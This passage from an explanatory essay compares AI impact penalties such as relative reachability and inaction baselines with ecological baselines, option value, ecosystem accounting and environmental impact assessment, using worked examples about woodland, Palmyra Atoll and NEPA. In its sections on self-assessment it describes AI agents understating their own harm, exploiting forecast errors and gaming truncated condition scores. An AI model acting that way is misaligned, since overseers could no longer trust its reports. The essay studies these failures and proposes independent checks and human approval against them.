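This works for an agent whose reward counts native seedlings. An agent that only maintains the atoll's research station gets no reward for the seedlings, so it leaves the rats alone. An agent that grows coconuts might eradicate the rats, but for the wrong reason, since rats eat coconuts and their seedlings. Wolf and colleagues found 13 times as many coconut seedlings in 2016 as before the eradication. The coconut grower would welcome them, even though the palms are not native and crowd out the trees that seabirds prefer. In each case, the agent counts the ecological benefit only if the designer has already put it in the reward.

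Lowering $\beta$ doesn't help. If the eradication earns 3 units, $\beta$ has to be below 4 for the agent to proceed. But if the list gave equal weight to three native species that the agent couldn't restore, wiping them out would also score 0.75, and the agent would do that for 3 units too. The designer could take rats, tiger mosquitoes and stomach worms off the list, but would have to know that they don't belong on Palmyra.

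An inaction rollout would also predict the spread of the palms and add any resulting losses to the penalty for removing the rats, as if nobody would ever control the palms. After that, the stepwise baseline would give the agent no reason to control them. The Nature Conservancy's *Conservation Partners Reach New Milestone at Palmyra Atoll* reports about two million palm seedlings by 2016 and a million palms removed by October 2021. *An invasive appetite* puts the cost at upwards of $2.2 million and notes that acting before the eradication could have reduced it.

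### The baselines ecologists use

Ecologists also debate what to compare an ecosystem with. Bull and colleagues distinguish a fixed baseline (the known state at some past date) from a counterfactual (what would have happened without the intervention). These correspond to the starting state and inaction baselines.

Bull and colleagues modelled schemes in which developers compensate for habitat they destroy, aiming for no net loss of biodiversity. The schemes were less likely to succeed against a fixed baseline where biodiversity was already declining. When the baseline was instead what would have happened without development, they could succeed only where biodiversity was declining, because elsewhere biodiversity would have fared better if nothing had been built.

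With a fixed baseline, what the penalty punishes depends heavily on the baseline's date. Bull and colleagues note that 74% of the Aral Sea's area has turned from salt lake into semi-arid scrubland. An agent whose baseline was set today would incur a penalty for flooding the scrub, even if it was restoring the sea.

A baseline that includes a projected trend is only as accurate as the forecast. In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues found that compensation schemes across Australia assumed background declines of up to 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed declines were more than five times as steep as recent losses of woody vegetation. Suppose an agent's inaction baseline uses the 4.2% figure for the 100 parcels, but the true rate is a fifth of that. After 20 years, about 84 parcels would have survived without the agent, but the baseline contains only 42. The agent can clear the other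 42 without falling below the baseline. Pannell Discussions (2025) makes the same point about compensation schemes, where whatever decline the rules assume "will become the reality".

The third option is to compare the site with similar sites that people have left largely undisturbed. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* describes how officials in Victoria used this method to score native vegetation. They compared a site's ecological attributes with those of intact sites of the same habitat type, then combined the score with the site's area.

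Reference sites could supply what the AI baselines lack, which is a way to tell improvement from damage. Let $D(s)$ be the distance between state $s$ and the range of conditions found at the reference sites. The designer could then use

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \max\big(D(s_t) - D(s'_t),\, 0\big)$$

with the stepwise inaction baseline as $s'_t$. The baseline separates the agent's effects from natural change, and $D$ shows whether those effects made the site better or worse. If the reference for Palmyra is an atoll without rats, mosquitoes or coconut plantations, neither the eradication nor the later removal of palms incurs a penalty. Blocking the wetland's channel again does. The formula still gives the agent no reason to start a repair, so that has to come from the task reward.

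Someone also has to choose which past state to use as the reference. According to Wolf and colleagues, people probably brought coconut palms to Palmyra within the past 1,500 years, and they planted many more between 1850 and 1970. A reference from just before the rats arrived would include plantations, while one from 2,000 years ago would probably have no coconut palms.

### Shifting baselines

People tend to choose baselines that are too recent. Ecologists call this shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation accepts as normal the conditions it grew up with, so gradual losses go unnoticed. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012, a UK conservation body set restoration objectives for it using data from the previous ten years and ignored two centuries of decline.

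The evidence for the syndrome is broad but uneven. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies. In 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly one way, older people had higher environmental baselines than younger people. The review counted results without accounting for their size or statistical significance. Only five of its 77 measures concerned biodiversity loss, and of those, three fitted the pattern and two were unclear.

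An AI agent could reproduce shifting baseline syndrome through the baseline its penalty uses. A starting-state baseline moves whenever somebody installs a new agent and treats the current landscape as the start, and a stepwise baseline moves every year. Storing the reference state separately from the agent would prevent this. The syndrome is harder to fix when it affects the people whose feedback decides which states matter most. If Soga and Gaston are right, many of them would accept an already depleted wood as normal. A designer could show them historical records of the site before asking for feedback.

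## How does it compare with option value and natural-capital accounting?

Economists had their own argument for caution about irreversible change decades before AI researchers proposed impact penalties. In the 1950s, economists comparing plans to dam a river counted electricity, flood control and navigation but left out the wilderness. Banzhaf's 2016 history describes how John Krutilla, who had evaluated dams this way himself, changed the method with his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". Krutilla pointed out that damming a canyon is irreversible, while preserving it leaves the option of damming it later. He also expected technology to keep supplying substitutes for the products of development, while demand for unspoiled places grew.

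Two papers from 1974 put this asymmetry into mathematics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's expected net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the project somewhat. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. It proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

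### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose people can develop a site now for a gain of 12. If they preserve it, they will learn next year whether preserving it is worth 20 or nothing, with equal odds. They can still develop it then, but for a gain of only 6. All figures are present values.

If people have to choose once and for all, developing is worth 12 and preserving is worth 10 on average, so they develop. If they wait, they can keep the site if preserving it proves to be worth 20, or develop it for a value of 6 if preserving it proves worthless. Waiting is worth $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 6 = 13$ on average, more than either choice made now.

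The quasi-option value, as Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it, is the value of postponing development when people expect to learn, minus the value of postponing it when they don't. If $V$ is the uncertain worth of the preserved site and $L$ is the yield of late development, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, L)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[V], L) = 13 - 10 = 3.$$

Developing now beats preserving for good by 2. That is less than 3, so people should wait. (Traeger's full rule adds a term for the benefit of developing late without having learned anything. It is zero here, because 6 is less than 10.)

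Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the quasi-option value can never be negative and doesn't depend on people disliking risk. But it can be zero. If the site's worse outcome were 8 instead of 0, people would preserve the site whatever they learned, so learning would have no value.

In the example, the prospect of learning makes preservation easier to justify. Without that prospect, preserving beats developing only if the chance that the site is worth 20 exceeds 60%, but with it, waiting is the better choice once that chance exceeds 43%.

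Economists define the term differently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the better of the two immediate choices, which gives 13 − 12 = 1. This is also the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investments. In this example theirs is 1 and the environmental one is 3, although Fisher argued that the two concepts are equivalent. Both lead to the same decision if people apply each with its own rule.

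The argument for waiting depends on an assumption that matters for AI agents. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the site. If people could discover the site's worth only by building on it, they would learn nothing by waiting, and developing would be the better choice, by 12 to 10. Land management often falls between these cases, and people may learn more from a small trial than from either leaving a place alone or converting all of it.

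Waiting can also do damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on emissions controls may be unrecoverable, but the warming caused by delaying them may also be irreversible. Similarly, a wetland may be lost if its manager waits for better evidence before clearing a blocked channel.

Few studies have estimated how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than two ordinary valuation questions: what the forests are worth to the rest of the world, and how fast their value rises as forest becomes scarcer. In a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements.

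### A penalty that cannot wait and see

Relative reachability also protects options, but it doesn't account for their value. In a model where the site has two states, preserved and developed, an agent can reach both from the preserved state but only one from the developed state. With no discount, development therefore incurs a penalty of 1/2, whether the site is known to be worthless or priceless. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues includes the probabilities of moving between states, but not the value of any state or the chance of learning more about it. The later future-tasks argument assumes that people are equally likely to ask for each state.

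This changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose its task reward is the income from development, which is 12 now or 6 next year, and the designer uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The scaled penalty for developing is $\beta/2$ in either year, ignoring any discount on later penalties, so waiting only reduces the agent's income. If $\beta$ is below 24, the agent develops the site immediately. If $\beta$ is above 24, it never develops it. Developing immediately is worth 12 to people and never developing is worth 10, so no fixed $\beta$ produces the 13 that they could get from waiting.

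People can get the 13 if they adjust $\beta$ later. Suppose the designer sets $\beta$ to 30 and lowers it to 2 if the site proves worthless. The agent then leaves the site alone this year and develops it next year only if $\beta$ has been lowered. Turner's team had corrections of this kind in mind when they argued for keeping options open. The penalty keeps the site available, but people have to find out what the site is worth and adjust $\beta$ accordingly.

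The penalty could instead equal the expected value of whatever the agent would destroy, updated as evidence arrives. This year's penalty would be 10, so developing now would earn the agent 2. Next year's would be either 20 or 0, so waiting would give it a 50% chance of earning 6, or 3 on average. The agent would therefore wait, even though its reward has no separate term for quasi-option value. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by A. Myrick Freeman and colleagues, which makes the general point that a decision maker who already plans for new information has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

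This solution requires the designer to supply figures like the 20, the 0 and the odds for everything the agent might destroy. Relative reachability is best seen as a fallback for someone who knows that options matter but doesn't know which ones do.

### The safe minimum standard

The odds and values are especially hard to estimate for species, so some economists proposed a rule that doesn't need these estimates, called the safe minimum standard. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, trace it to S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, who wrote of a "critical zone" in which so few members of a species survive, or so little habitat remains, that its future is in doubt. The rule is to keep the species out of this zone.

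Under the safe minimum standard, society should avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large (Bishop, 1978, *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*). What counts as unacceptably large depends on what people today owe to later generations. Bishop originally derived the rule by treating the decision as a game against nature in which people try to limit their worst possible loss. But in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (1991), Ready and Bishop found that an equally plausible version of the game favours extinction. They concluded that game theory can't justify the standard, however appealing it seems.

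The remaining argument rests on fairness and ignorance. Extinction leaves later generations with risks they didn't choose, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on those risks. Bishop and Scott use the word "nescience" for cases where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Relative reachability can't represent nescience, just as it couldn't register the unlisted beetle.

Bishop and Scott recommend treating the standard as a "soft constraint". Analysts assume that people will meet it, work out what that would cost, and let society decide whether the cost is too high. An agent could follow the same procedure. Suppose the designer of the woodland agent sets the standard at 50 parcels, and clearing a parcel earns 3 units of crop reward. When 50 parcels are left, the agent stops and reports that sparing them means giving up 150 units of reward. People then decide whether to let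 it continue clearing.

Unlike a fixed $\beta$ or a hard cap, the soft constraint leaves the decision to people, which seems right for rare, permanent choices. It would work poorly for a thousand small decisions a day, because people would soon approve them without looking. The ecologically important decisions therefore have to be few, and the designer has to set the threshold well outside the critical zone.

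### Opening and closing balances

Knowing how close a wood is to its critical zone requires keeping count of what is left, which ecosystem accounting can do for a region or a whole country. In 2021 the United Nations adopted an international standard for it, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting – Ecosystem Accounting (SEEA EA). *Balancing the books of nature by accounting for ecosystem condition* (Parkhurst, Standish and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to woodland restoration in Western Australia.

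The system treats ecosystems as natural capital, meaning assets that yield benefits over time. An extent account records the area of each type of ecosystem, and a condition account records the quality of those ecosystems. Both show an opening balance, the changes over the period and a closing balance. Other accounts record the services that ecosystems provide, such as timber or clean water, and estimate their value in money.

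Governments and researchers have compiled such accounts for individual regions and for countries such as the Netherlands. A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 requires member states to include ecosystem accounts in their statistics.

The accountant builds up a condition score in three stages. The first is to measure variables such as tree cover, soil phosphorus and the number of ant species. The next is to rescale each variable against a reference condition, using

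$$I = \frac{V - V_L}{V_H - V_L}$$

where $V$ is the measured value, $V_H$ is its value in good condition and $V_L$ is its value in poor condition. The result runs from 0 to 1. The last stage is to average these indicators into one index.

Parkhurst and colleagues studied a region that has lost about 90% of its native vegetation. They took $V_H$ from intact eucalypt woodland and $V_L$ from fallow cropland, which they treated as collapsed woodland. They then scored former fields where people had planted native trees and shrubs about ten years earlier. The opening balance was 0% and the closing balance was 50%. For the opening balance, they measured unplanted fields as a stand-in for the planted fields' earlier condition.

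The components of the average differ widely. The index gives equal weight to five classes of variable, so each can contribute at most 20 points. The physical state of the soil contributed 15 and the composition of plant and invertebrate species contributed 7, which means the planted fields had closed about three-quarters of the gap in soil structure but about a third of the gap in species. This agrees with the evidence from Ecuador that species composition is among the last things to recover.

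The standard method also truncates values outside the reference range, assuming they will be rare. In this study, 40% of values fell outside it. Truncation made little difference to the total, which was 46% without it and with ecological thresholds taken into account. But it could hide real damage elsewhere. Parkhurst and colleagues give 30% to 70% as the healthy range of tree cover in a woodland, and they warn that a nutrient level above the reference can be a sign of pollution. An agent rewarded for the truncated index could plant trees far too densely, or let phosphorus build up in the soil, and still get the maximum score for both.

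The condition accounts also don't separate recovery that people caused from recovery that would have happened anyway. Parkhurst and colleagues propose a separate entry for each, based on comparisons with similar unrestored sites. Those control sites would serve the same purpose as an inaction baseline, but people can measure them instead of relying on the agent's model.

### Ten parcels cleared, ten planted

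Suppose the 100 parcels of old woodland have a condition of 0.9. The agent clears ten of them for crops and plants trees on ten adjacent bare parcels. At the end of the year, the newly planted parcels have a condition of 0.2.

If the accountant classes the young trees as woodland, the extent account shows 100 parcels at both the start and the end. The condition-weighted extent, which multiplies each parcel by its condition, falls from 90 to 83, with 81 from the remaining old parcels and 2 from the young ones. If regrowth is certain, the undiscounted unreachability penalty is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year it is 0.55, the same as for a single parcel.

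Condition-weighted extent therefore deals well with widespread, reversible damage, which is the kind reachability handles worst. Its weakness is that a large area of poor habitat can make up for the loss of a small area of good habitat. The agent could offset its ten clearings by planting 45 parcels instead of ten. It could also clear 71 old parcels and plant 320 new ones. The total would rise slightly, from 90 to 90.1, but the bird would die out because only 29 old parcels would be left.

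### Adding up in money

Monetary accounts allow far broader substitution, because they can add the value of woodland to the value of machinery. Suppose the agent clears ten parcels of old woodland worth 2 units each, so the value of the woodland falls by 20. If the new farmland and machinery are worth 30, total wealth rises by 10.

Whether this counts as sustainable depends on which assets may replace which. The agent passes under *weak sustainability*, which requires only that the total value of natural and manufactured capital does not fall, but fails under *strong sustainability*, which requires people to maintain natural capital itself. If a strong rule adds up natural assets in money, though, a gain in one can still hide a loss in another. If a nearby fishery grew in value by 25, total natural capital would have increased.

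For this reason, many ecological economists single out *critical natural capital*, the part that nothing else can replace. Each critical asset has to stay above its own minimum, measured in physical units. For the bird, only the last 30 of the 100 parcels are critical. The safe minimum standard is one way to set such a minimum.

The same distinction applies to impact penalties. The agent's total reward, $r - \beta d$, follows weak sustainability, since enough wheat can compensate for any loss of options, with $\beta$ as the exchange rate. Relative reachability itself is closer to strong sustainability because it counts only losses, so creating new options doesn't offset an extinction. The agent can still offset the extinction penalty in its total reward by growing enough wheat.

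Prices can also misrepresent scarcity. At 2 units a parcel, the account shows the same loss for the first clearing as for the seventy-first, which kills the bird. If the price rises to 5 by the time only 50 parcels remain, the woodland's value rises from 200 to 250 even though half of it is gone. Accountants can record price changes separately so that they don't hide the lost woodland, but the account would still show the same loss for the first and seventy-first clearings.

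Estimates for biodiversity as a whole can look surprisingly low. Bishop and Scott discuss one by Simpson and Craft, who valued species as sources of new medicines. They estimated that losing a quarter of the world's species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of gross world product. They left out farming, energy and the ecological functions people depend on. They also used a 3% discount rate, which reduces a dollar lost a century from now to about five cents.

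Despite these problems, there is a good case for valuing nature in money, and some of the best evidence comes from Hells Canyon on the Snake River. In 1967 the US Supreme Court told the Federal Power Commission to consider whether anyone should build another dam there at all. Krutilla and his colleagues then calculated how much the undammed canyon would have to be worth to justify leaving it alone. According to Banzhaf, the answer was between $52,000 and $147,000 in the first year, growing after that. The best estimates of the canyon's value for recreation alone were several times higher. The economists could therefore recommend preservation without having to defend a price for the canyon's existence, which would have been much harder.

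Before that, official calculations had given the canyon no value. The conservationist Aldo Leopold had complained that most members of the natural community have no economic value, so people who love them have to invent one. Krutilla replied, in effect, that this love is itself an economic value, because people would give up other things to keep them. This helps a rare orchid only if enough people care about it, but valuing the orchid at zero wouldn't help it at all.

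A designer who uses an impact penalty also has to set a price. If the agent's reward is a farm's profit in dollars, then $\beta$ is the number of dollars that would justify a complete loss of reachability. Choosing $\beta$ by trial and error still sets that price, but without any evidence about what people would lose. The Hells Canyon method would be a better start, because the designer could work out the smallest $\beta$ that protects the woodland and then ask whether the woodland is plausibly worth at least that much.

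### Where each method is blind

The table compares the two measures for four changes to the woodland. The penalty is for making the original wood unreachable, assuming that cleared parcels regrow in 80 years and that the bird and the orchid live nowhere else.

| Change | Condition-weighted extent | Penalty, no discount | Penalty, 0.99 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 10 old parcels, plant 10 | −7 | 0 | 0.55 |
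| Deer lower the condition of all 100 parcels from 0.9 to 0.8 for five years | −10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Clear 71 old parcels, plant 320; the bird dies out | +0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dig up the last plants of a rare orchid | about 0 | 1 | 1 |

The accounts record the first two changes but not the others. The penalty does the reverse, except that with a discount it assigns 0.55 to the first change. The deer count against the agent only if it let them in. Adding the two measures together would require deciding how many parcels an orchid is worth, so it makes more sense to keep them separate.

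Accounts also handle the passage of time better in one respect. If the ten cleared parcels stay bare for 80 years, they are missing from 80 closing balances, and the yearly shortfalls add up to a recovery debt. The accounts also include the neighbours' clearing, whereas a stepwise penalty largely leaves out both that clearing and the recovery debt.

But a closing balance describes only the present. It counts a species that will die out in 50 years as fully present, whereas an inaction rollout can register at least part of the loss. It also doesn't distinguish a temporary collapse from a lasting one. Two murky lakes with the same plants, fish and phosphorus level would have the same condition score, even if one would clear after phosphorus fell by 0.01 milligrams per litre, which takes the agent a year, and the other, like Lake Veluwe, needed 16 years of reductions. With a discount factor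 of 0.99 per year and clear water as the goal, the penalty would be 0.01 for the first lake and 0.15 for the second.

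## How does it compare with environmental impact assessment?

Governments usually deal with a project's side effects by requiring a study of them before approving it. The United States made this a legal duty in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. Most countries have since adopted some version of the procedure, which is called environmental impact assessment. Like an impact penalty, it compares what would happen if an action were taken with what would happen otherwise, but it produces a report, and people then decide what to do.

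### From screening to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to clear 20 of the 100 parcels of old woodland for a quarry. The authority first decides how much study the project needs, a step called screening. The current text of the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) lets an agency skip the study if the project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect. Otherwise the agency writes a full environmental impact statement if it foresees a significant effect, and a shorter environmental assessment if it foresees none or doesn't know.

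Next comes scoping, when the authority chooses which effects to study and over what area and period. Ecologists survey the site to establish a baseline and predict how the quarry would change it. Assessors judge which predicted changes are significant. They compare alternatives, such as a smaller quarry, another site or no quarry, and propose mitigation, which should avoid damage where possible and compensate only for what remains. Then the authority decides whether to approve the quarry. If it does, monitoring should show whether the predictions were right.

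Countries divide the work of environmental impact assessment differently. Under the consolidated directive of the European Union (2014), the developer writes the report. The authority then consults the public, examines the evidence and reaches a reasoned conclusion, which it must take into account in its decision.

Under NEPA, an agency may approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm, which is why the U.S. Supreme Court called the law "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in 2025. A large enough impact penalty stops an AI agent from acting, but it produces no explanation of the harm.

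### Irreversibility among other criteria

Under NEPA, an impact statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The US Forest Service's handbook long gave the two adjectives separate meanings. An irreversible commitment was a loss of future options, as when a mine uses up its ore. An irretrievable commitment was a loss of production or use for a period of time. If the service turned a wood into a ski area, the timber that would have grown there was irretrievable, even though trees could return later.

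Reachability penalties measure irreversible loss fairly directly. They largely miss irretrievable loss, because the stepwise version adds very little penalty while an agent keeps a cleared parcel bare. American foresters had a term for this second kind of loss decades before anyone proposed the penalty.

According to the U.S. Code, the clause covered commitments of "resources" in general until Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. Read literally, the new wording may exclude a private wood cleared under a federal permit, although the statement must still describe the foreseeable environmental effects.

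Irreversibility has a smaller role in European law. *Directive 2014/52/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lists eight considerations for judging a project's likely impact, one of which is the impact's "expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility". Others include the impact's magnitude and spatial extent, its probability, and how it accumulates with the impacts of other projects.

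A discounted reachability penalty combines some of these, since it depends on how likely recovery is and how long it takes. It can leave out magnitude, as the deer cull showed, whereas an assessor using the European list would have to consider the number of deer separately. But the list has no weights, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the cull and still disagree about whether it was significant.

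### Valued components

Assessors can't study everything in an ecosystem, so in Canada they choose a set of "valued components" near the start and organize the rest of the work around them. *An Ecological Framework for Environmental Impact Assessment in Canada* (Beanlands and Duinker, 1983) set out this approach. A component might be caribou, salmon or drinking water. For each one, assessors choose something measurable, such as the number of breeding females, and ideally a threshold beyond which a change counts as significant.

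A general reachability penalty was supposed to make this step unnecessary. The four goals that gave the three pollinators sensible penalties are, in effect, a list of valued components. Canadian practice at least has a procedure for writing such a list, and it lets local people and Indigenous communities propose components that a company's consultants would have missed, though it still leaves out a beetle that nobody knows about.

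Choosing good components doesn't guarantee honest judgements about them. *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten assessments from British Columbia. The assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the components and hardly ever found a significant impact. Whenever a predicted impact exceeded a threshold, they still judged it insignificant. One reason they gave was that existing pressures had already pushed the component past the threshold. The stepwise penalty's arithmetic produces a similar mistake when it gives an agent only a tenth of the full penalty for wiping out a frog that would have disappeared in ten years anyway.

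Ten assessments from one province are a small sample. But a formula has an advantage here, because the designer fixes the number and the agent can't change it by arguing.

### Projects that add up

Many laws also require assessors to consider cumulative effects, because an assessment of one quarry can overlook the five already in the valley. Canada included this duty in its first assessment act in 1992. From 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, required US agencies to consider these effects (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*).

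Strategic assessment tackles the problem earlier by studying a whole plan or programme before anyone proposes individual projects. A 2001 European Union directive requires it for many public plans. NEPA allows a similar study, called a programmatic document. An agency can rely on one for five years without reviewing it, unless important new facts emerge. After five years, the agency has to check that the analysis is still valid.

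American practice on cumulative effects has changed sharply since the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, in which it mentioned but didn't fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. An appeals court cancelled the approval, partly for this reason.

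The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that courts should defer to the agency about how far its study should extend. Polluted run-off that travels miles downstream from the railway can still count, because it comes from the railway itself. The Court added that a flawed statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval based on it.

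The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) also completed the withdrawal of the federal rules, which began in February 2025. The law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main framework now. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, soon used this freedom in an order of 18 June 2026, which found that a separate analysis of cumulative effects "exceeds what NEPA requires" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026, *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis*). Its chair, Laura Swett, said the commission would stop spending staff time on such analyses (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). Further changes may follow, as the Senate passed a bipartisan bill on 19 November 2026 to speed up permits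 for energy and infrastructure (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).

The Court assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining later, but Kranz and Perls worry that some of those projects may be exempt from review. The ruling also makes it harder to distinguish separate projects from unlawful "segmentation", in which an agency divides one project into pieces to make its effects look smaller.

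### What counts as the agent's doing

The inaction rollout in an impact penalty applies a "but for" test of causation. It counts any loss that would not have happened without the agent's action, including losses that other people cause. The Court held that this test isn't enough under NEPA, because somebody else's separate project breaks the chain of causation.

Suppose 60 parcels of the woodland are standing and an agent builds a road that takes up two. Because of the road, landowners clear another 30 parcels over the next ten years, which leaves 28, and the bird dies out. An assessment of the road alone would report that 58 parcels remain and that the bird survives. Suppose also that "bird alive" is on the agent's list with a weight of 1 and that the discount is 0.99 a year. If the agent's model predicts the landowners' response, the penalty for building the road is $0.99^{10}$, or about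 0.90.

The penalty is ecologically right here. A defender of the Court's rule could answer that the landowners are responsible for their own clearing, and that predictions about other people's future projects are often speculative. Both points have some force for a railway board with limited legal powers. Justice Sotomayor relied on those limits in a separate opinion, reasoning that the board had no legal power to reject the railway on the basis of what others would do with the oil. An AI agent can nearly always decline to act, so it could rarely use that defence.

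A but-for test also has a gap, as the example of two agents with 11 clearings each showed. A cumulative assessment covers that case because assessors examine the combined result without first establishing who caused it.

Segmentation is easier to prevent with a penalty. If a law requires assessment only for clearings of ten parcels or more, a developer who wants 72 parcels can avoid assessment by proposing eight clearings of nine, much as landholders cleared most of the Australian habitat without one. In a static world, the developer would gain nothing by splitting the clearing under relative reachability, unless the designer had added a tolerance for small changes.

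### How accurate are the predictions?

Auditors have checked few of the predictions in environmental impact assessments against what happened, partly because many are too vague to check. *Post-development audits to investigate the accuracy of environmental impact predictions* (Bisset, 1984) describes an audit of 791 predictions about four British developments. The auditors could test only 77, of which 57 were probably accurate.

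*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) looked only at testable, quantified predictions. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% is a perfect match. Accuracy was lower where the damage was more severe than expected (33%) than where it was as expected or milder (53%). These audits are decades old and better models now exist, but the pattern is a concern for a penalty that also depends entirely on forecasts, because accuracy matters most when the damage is worse than expected.

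*The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), a review of earlier research, found that assessment usually had only a moderate influence on the design and approval of projects. Its full influence is hard to measure, because a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst option before anyone writes it down. The Australian research led by Maitz avoids part of this problem by measuring lost habitat, but its results were no more encouraging.

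An impact penalty at least affects the agent's decision by design, but the forecast and $\beta$ determine whether it pushes that decision in the right direction.

### Who judges, and who can object

A penalty can apply to every action, however small, and takes no longer than the agent's own planning. Under NEPA, an agency has two years to complete a full environmental impact statement, or one year if the project's sponsor pays a fee of 125% of the expected cost. That timescale might suit a railway, but it is too slow for an agent that decides every morning which meadow to mow. However, an assessment considers the whole project before work begins, which is an advantage over a penalty.

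The agent also compares far more alternatives. An impact statement covers a "reasonable range", which often means a handful, while a planning agent may evaluate thousands of routes for the same road. But the agent considers only ways of earning its task reward, whereas an assessor can point out that the town could buy its stone elsewhere instead of opening a quarry.

NEPA also requires an impact statement to analyse any harm from not going ahead with the proposed action. An impact penalty measured against inaction sets that harm to zero by definition. If a blocked channel is drying out a wetland, only the impact statement would include the loss of the wetland from leaving the channel blocked.

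The largest difference is that the public can challenge an environmental impact assessment. The railway board held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Someone who has walked in a wood for thirty years may know about an orchid that no survey recorded, and can report it during the assessment. An agent computes its penalty privately, thousands of times a day, and outsiders cannot dispute the figures.

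These opportunities are shrinking in the United States. Kranz and Perls describe a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah that the Department of the Interior assessed under emergency procedures, which allow as little as 14 days. The department didn't seek public comment, and gave Tribal Nations seven days. But a right to object can also delay projects meant to reduce environmental harm. The Supreme Court complained that opponents have used NEPA to fight wind and solar farms. *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reports that clean-energy advocates regard faster permits as crucial for replacing fossil fuels, although some environmentalists are sceptical.

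### Understating harm without lying

A developer who writes its own impact report has a reason to understate the harm. NEPA also allows developers to write their own reports, but the federal agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it. An AI agent that calculates its own penalty has the same incentive as the developer.

Even an agent with a fixed, unbiased model has this problem, because it chooses the action that looks best and so tends to choose actions whose harm the model underestimates. Suppose several routes for a road earn the same reward and each has a true penalty of 0.5. The model's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the route with the lowest estimate.

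| Routes compared | Average estimate for the chosen route | True penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

This problem also affects an assessor who compares three routes, but only slightly. It is worse for the agent because it can search thousands. If $\beta$ is 10 and the road earns 3 units, the agent would refuse all of these routes if it knew the true penalty, but after comparing a thousand it would usually find one that seems acceptable.

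### What a penalty could borrow

Independent evaluation is the most useful feature to copy from environmental impact assessment. If a second model, with errors unrelated to the first model's, estimates the penalty for the route the agent has chosen, its estimate will average 0.5 however many routes the agent searched. The two models would need different data and preferably different builders, because the check would not reveal errors they shared.

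The designer could also require the agent to submit a plan before its first action, as in strategic assessment. A plan to clear 72 parcels would show the loss of the bird, and people could object or propose changes. Approval could expire after five years, like the time limit on relying on a programmatic document, or sooner if a survey finds something new. Routine actions within an approved plan wouldn't need separate review, so people would have a manageable number of decisions to make. The plan should include a no-action forecast, so that people learn about the drying wetland even though the penalty gives the agent no reason to save it.

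The two methods make opposite errors about mitigation. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing more to limit the damage. Assessments often give credit for every promised measure, as with the mine whose owner had to restore more finch habitat than the surrounding area could supply. A reasonable compromise would be to reduce the penalty only as measurements at the site show that the restoration is succeeding.

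Those measurements would also test the agent's forecasts. Say the agent expects cleared parcels to recover in 80 years, $\beta$ is 5 and each parcel earns 3 units. The scaled penalty is about 2.8, so the agent clears. Ten years later, surveyors find the first parcels recovering at half the predicted speed. Recovery would then take 160 years, which raises the penalty to about 4.0, and the agent stops. Because the correction can't undo ten years of clearing, it would be wise to let the agent begin with one or two parcels.

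## Can present AI agents apply such a penalty?

Present agents can apply a rough version of this penalty to software, where designers can list most of what an action changes, and to a single well-mapped site, if somebody gives them a model of it. But an agent that buys timber or fish from distant suppliers lacks most of the information it would need to apply it.

### Too many states to compare

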